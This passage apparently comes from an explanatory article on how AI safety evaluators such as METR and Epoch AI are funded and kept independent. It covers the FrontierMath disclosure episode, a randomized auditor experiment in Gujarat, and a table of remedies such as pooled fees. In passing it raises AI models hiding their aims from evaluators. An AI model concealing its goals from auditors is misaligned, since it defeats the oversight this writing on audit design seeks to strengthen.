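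The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for independence. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they said that evaluators should:

- not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies
- have no other significant business with them
- accept no payment or reward that depends on what they find.

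Accenture seems to fail the second condition. METR appears to meet all three, although free tokens and access are close to a reward if a company can withdraw them after a critical report. None of the conditions concerns funders' shares, so even strict critics of the industry did not include shareholdings in their minimum test.

There is a reasonable case for letting companies pay for evaluations. Donations could not support teams of evaluators inside every frontier company for decades, and accountants and crash testers charge for their work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly as part of a well-established industry. AVERI, a nonprofit that develops AI auditing, refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts free use of their models, according to MINT Research's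 *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It took no payment for a recent audit of Google DeepMind. Its head, Miles Brundage, has suggested paying for many more audits with pooled industry funding.

### When Epoch AI kept a funder secret

An earlier case shows how secrecy can hurt an evaluator's reputation. In late 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2%. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed only around that time that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions.

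Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know this. Epoch apologised in January 2025 and said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. To check the results, Epoch was also preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see.

The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model was different, OpenAI had probably given its version more computing power, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. But the question of cheating would have been less urgent if the funding had been public from the start. Disclosing it later could not restore the trust of contributors who might have refused to take part had they known.

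Epoch now publishes the larger donations it receives. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $34.6 million from Coefficient since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch also ranks Anthropic's models against their rivals, so Bass's question applies more directly to Epoch than to METR, but readers can see these donations and judge Epoch's independence for themselves.

### An experiment with auditors in India

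The best evidence on how to pay evaluators comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Large polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly selected 233 for the new rules:

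- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, not from the plant.
- Other technicians visited some plants again soon afterwards and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the technicians.

The other 240 plants kept the old system, and the researchers measured their pollution independently too. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors reported numbers just under the limit, which suggests that they made them up.

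Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them, so the problem was mostly the system rather than a few dishonest people.

The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest improvement compared with how much pollution varied between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They faced the greatest risk of punishment because the regulator mainly penalized extreme violations.

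The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the common pool or the repeated measurements. Copying only the pool might achieve much less. A technician can also repeat a smoke measurement in an afternoon, whereas two good teams might disagree for months about whether an AI model is hiding its aims. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, but an honest report on an AI model would depend on publicity, customers or a future law to have any effect.

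### What the remedies would cost

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from short audits with limited access to continuous checks that would work even if a company tried to deceive the auditor. To keep auditors independent, it recommends that they disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between AI companies and auditing firms, and that the field look for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies.

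Those ideas and the obvious alternatives deal with different conflicts:

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Secret payments and ties | Little money, but readers have to guess how much to discount a report |
| Recusal (keeping people with a conflict off a case) | Friendship, family and job offers | Loses some of the few people with the right skills |
| Selling the shares | A funder's financial interest | Tax, and any later gains |
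| A blind trust, whose owner doesn't know what it holds | The owner's knowledge of the shares | Management fees and loss of control |
| Pooled fees | Payment by the company judged | Needs a neutral body to collect the money and assign the work |
| Several funders | Dependence on one donor | More time spent raising money |
| Public auditors | Private funding of every kind | Taxes, slow hiring and political pressure |

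Disclosure is worth having because it takes little effort, but it can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people guessed how much money was in a jar with help from an adviser who earned more if the guess was too high. When advisers disclosed this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not correct for it enough.

Selling the Anthropic shares would remove the conflict that Bass complained about. If Good Ventures held $7.7 billion of shares and almost all of it was profit, the 1.39% federal tax on private foundations' investment income would take about $107 million. Missed gains could cost more. A foundation that sold in early 2025 for $500 million would have missed up to $7.2 billion by May 2026, enough to cover METR's recent fundraising a hundred times over. Selling would also give up the hedge against fast AI progress. Coefficient's policy of giving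 shares to the Against Malaria Foundation covers its own future investments, not the stake that Moskovitz had already donated.

A blind trust would do little here, because everyone would know that it started with Anthropic shares, and it would become blind only once the trustee had sold them.

Having several funders makes an evaluator more independent only if they don't all own the same shares. METR's list of supporters looks diverse, but Moskovitz, Tallinn and Schmidt all invested in Anthropic's first round. METR could ask every large donor to disclose their AI shares, then publish the percentage of its budget that comes from people who own them, though it would lose some donors who value their privacy.

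Public auditors would avoid most of these problems. But Berger told Semafor that the American and British government institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and a government that wants its own companies to win may not want bad news about them. METR already gets some money from the UK's institute and the EU's AI Office, so a mix of public and private funding is possible.

Of the seven, pooled fees have the best evidence. If the six companies in the White House accord split a $200 million annual pool equally, each would pay about $33 million. A body that none of them controlled could then assign evaluators at random and pay a second team to repeat some of the work. The companies would object that they could no longer keep out an evaluator they didn't trust with their secrets. That worry is reasonable, because METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to some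 public models, although it believes nobody got any sensitive information.

Of these remedies, only a public auditor with legal powers would stop a company from ending an evaluator's access. A contract could make that harder by guaranteeing access for three years, letting the company end it early only for a listed reason such as a leak, and sending any dispute to an arbitrator, as the clothing brands agreed to do in Bangladesh. Anthropic would risk being stuck with a poor evaluator for three years, but METR would have much less reason to worry about how Anthropic would react to its next report.
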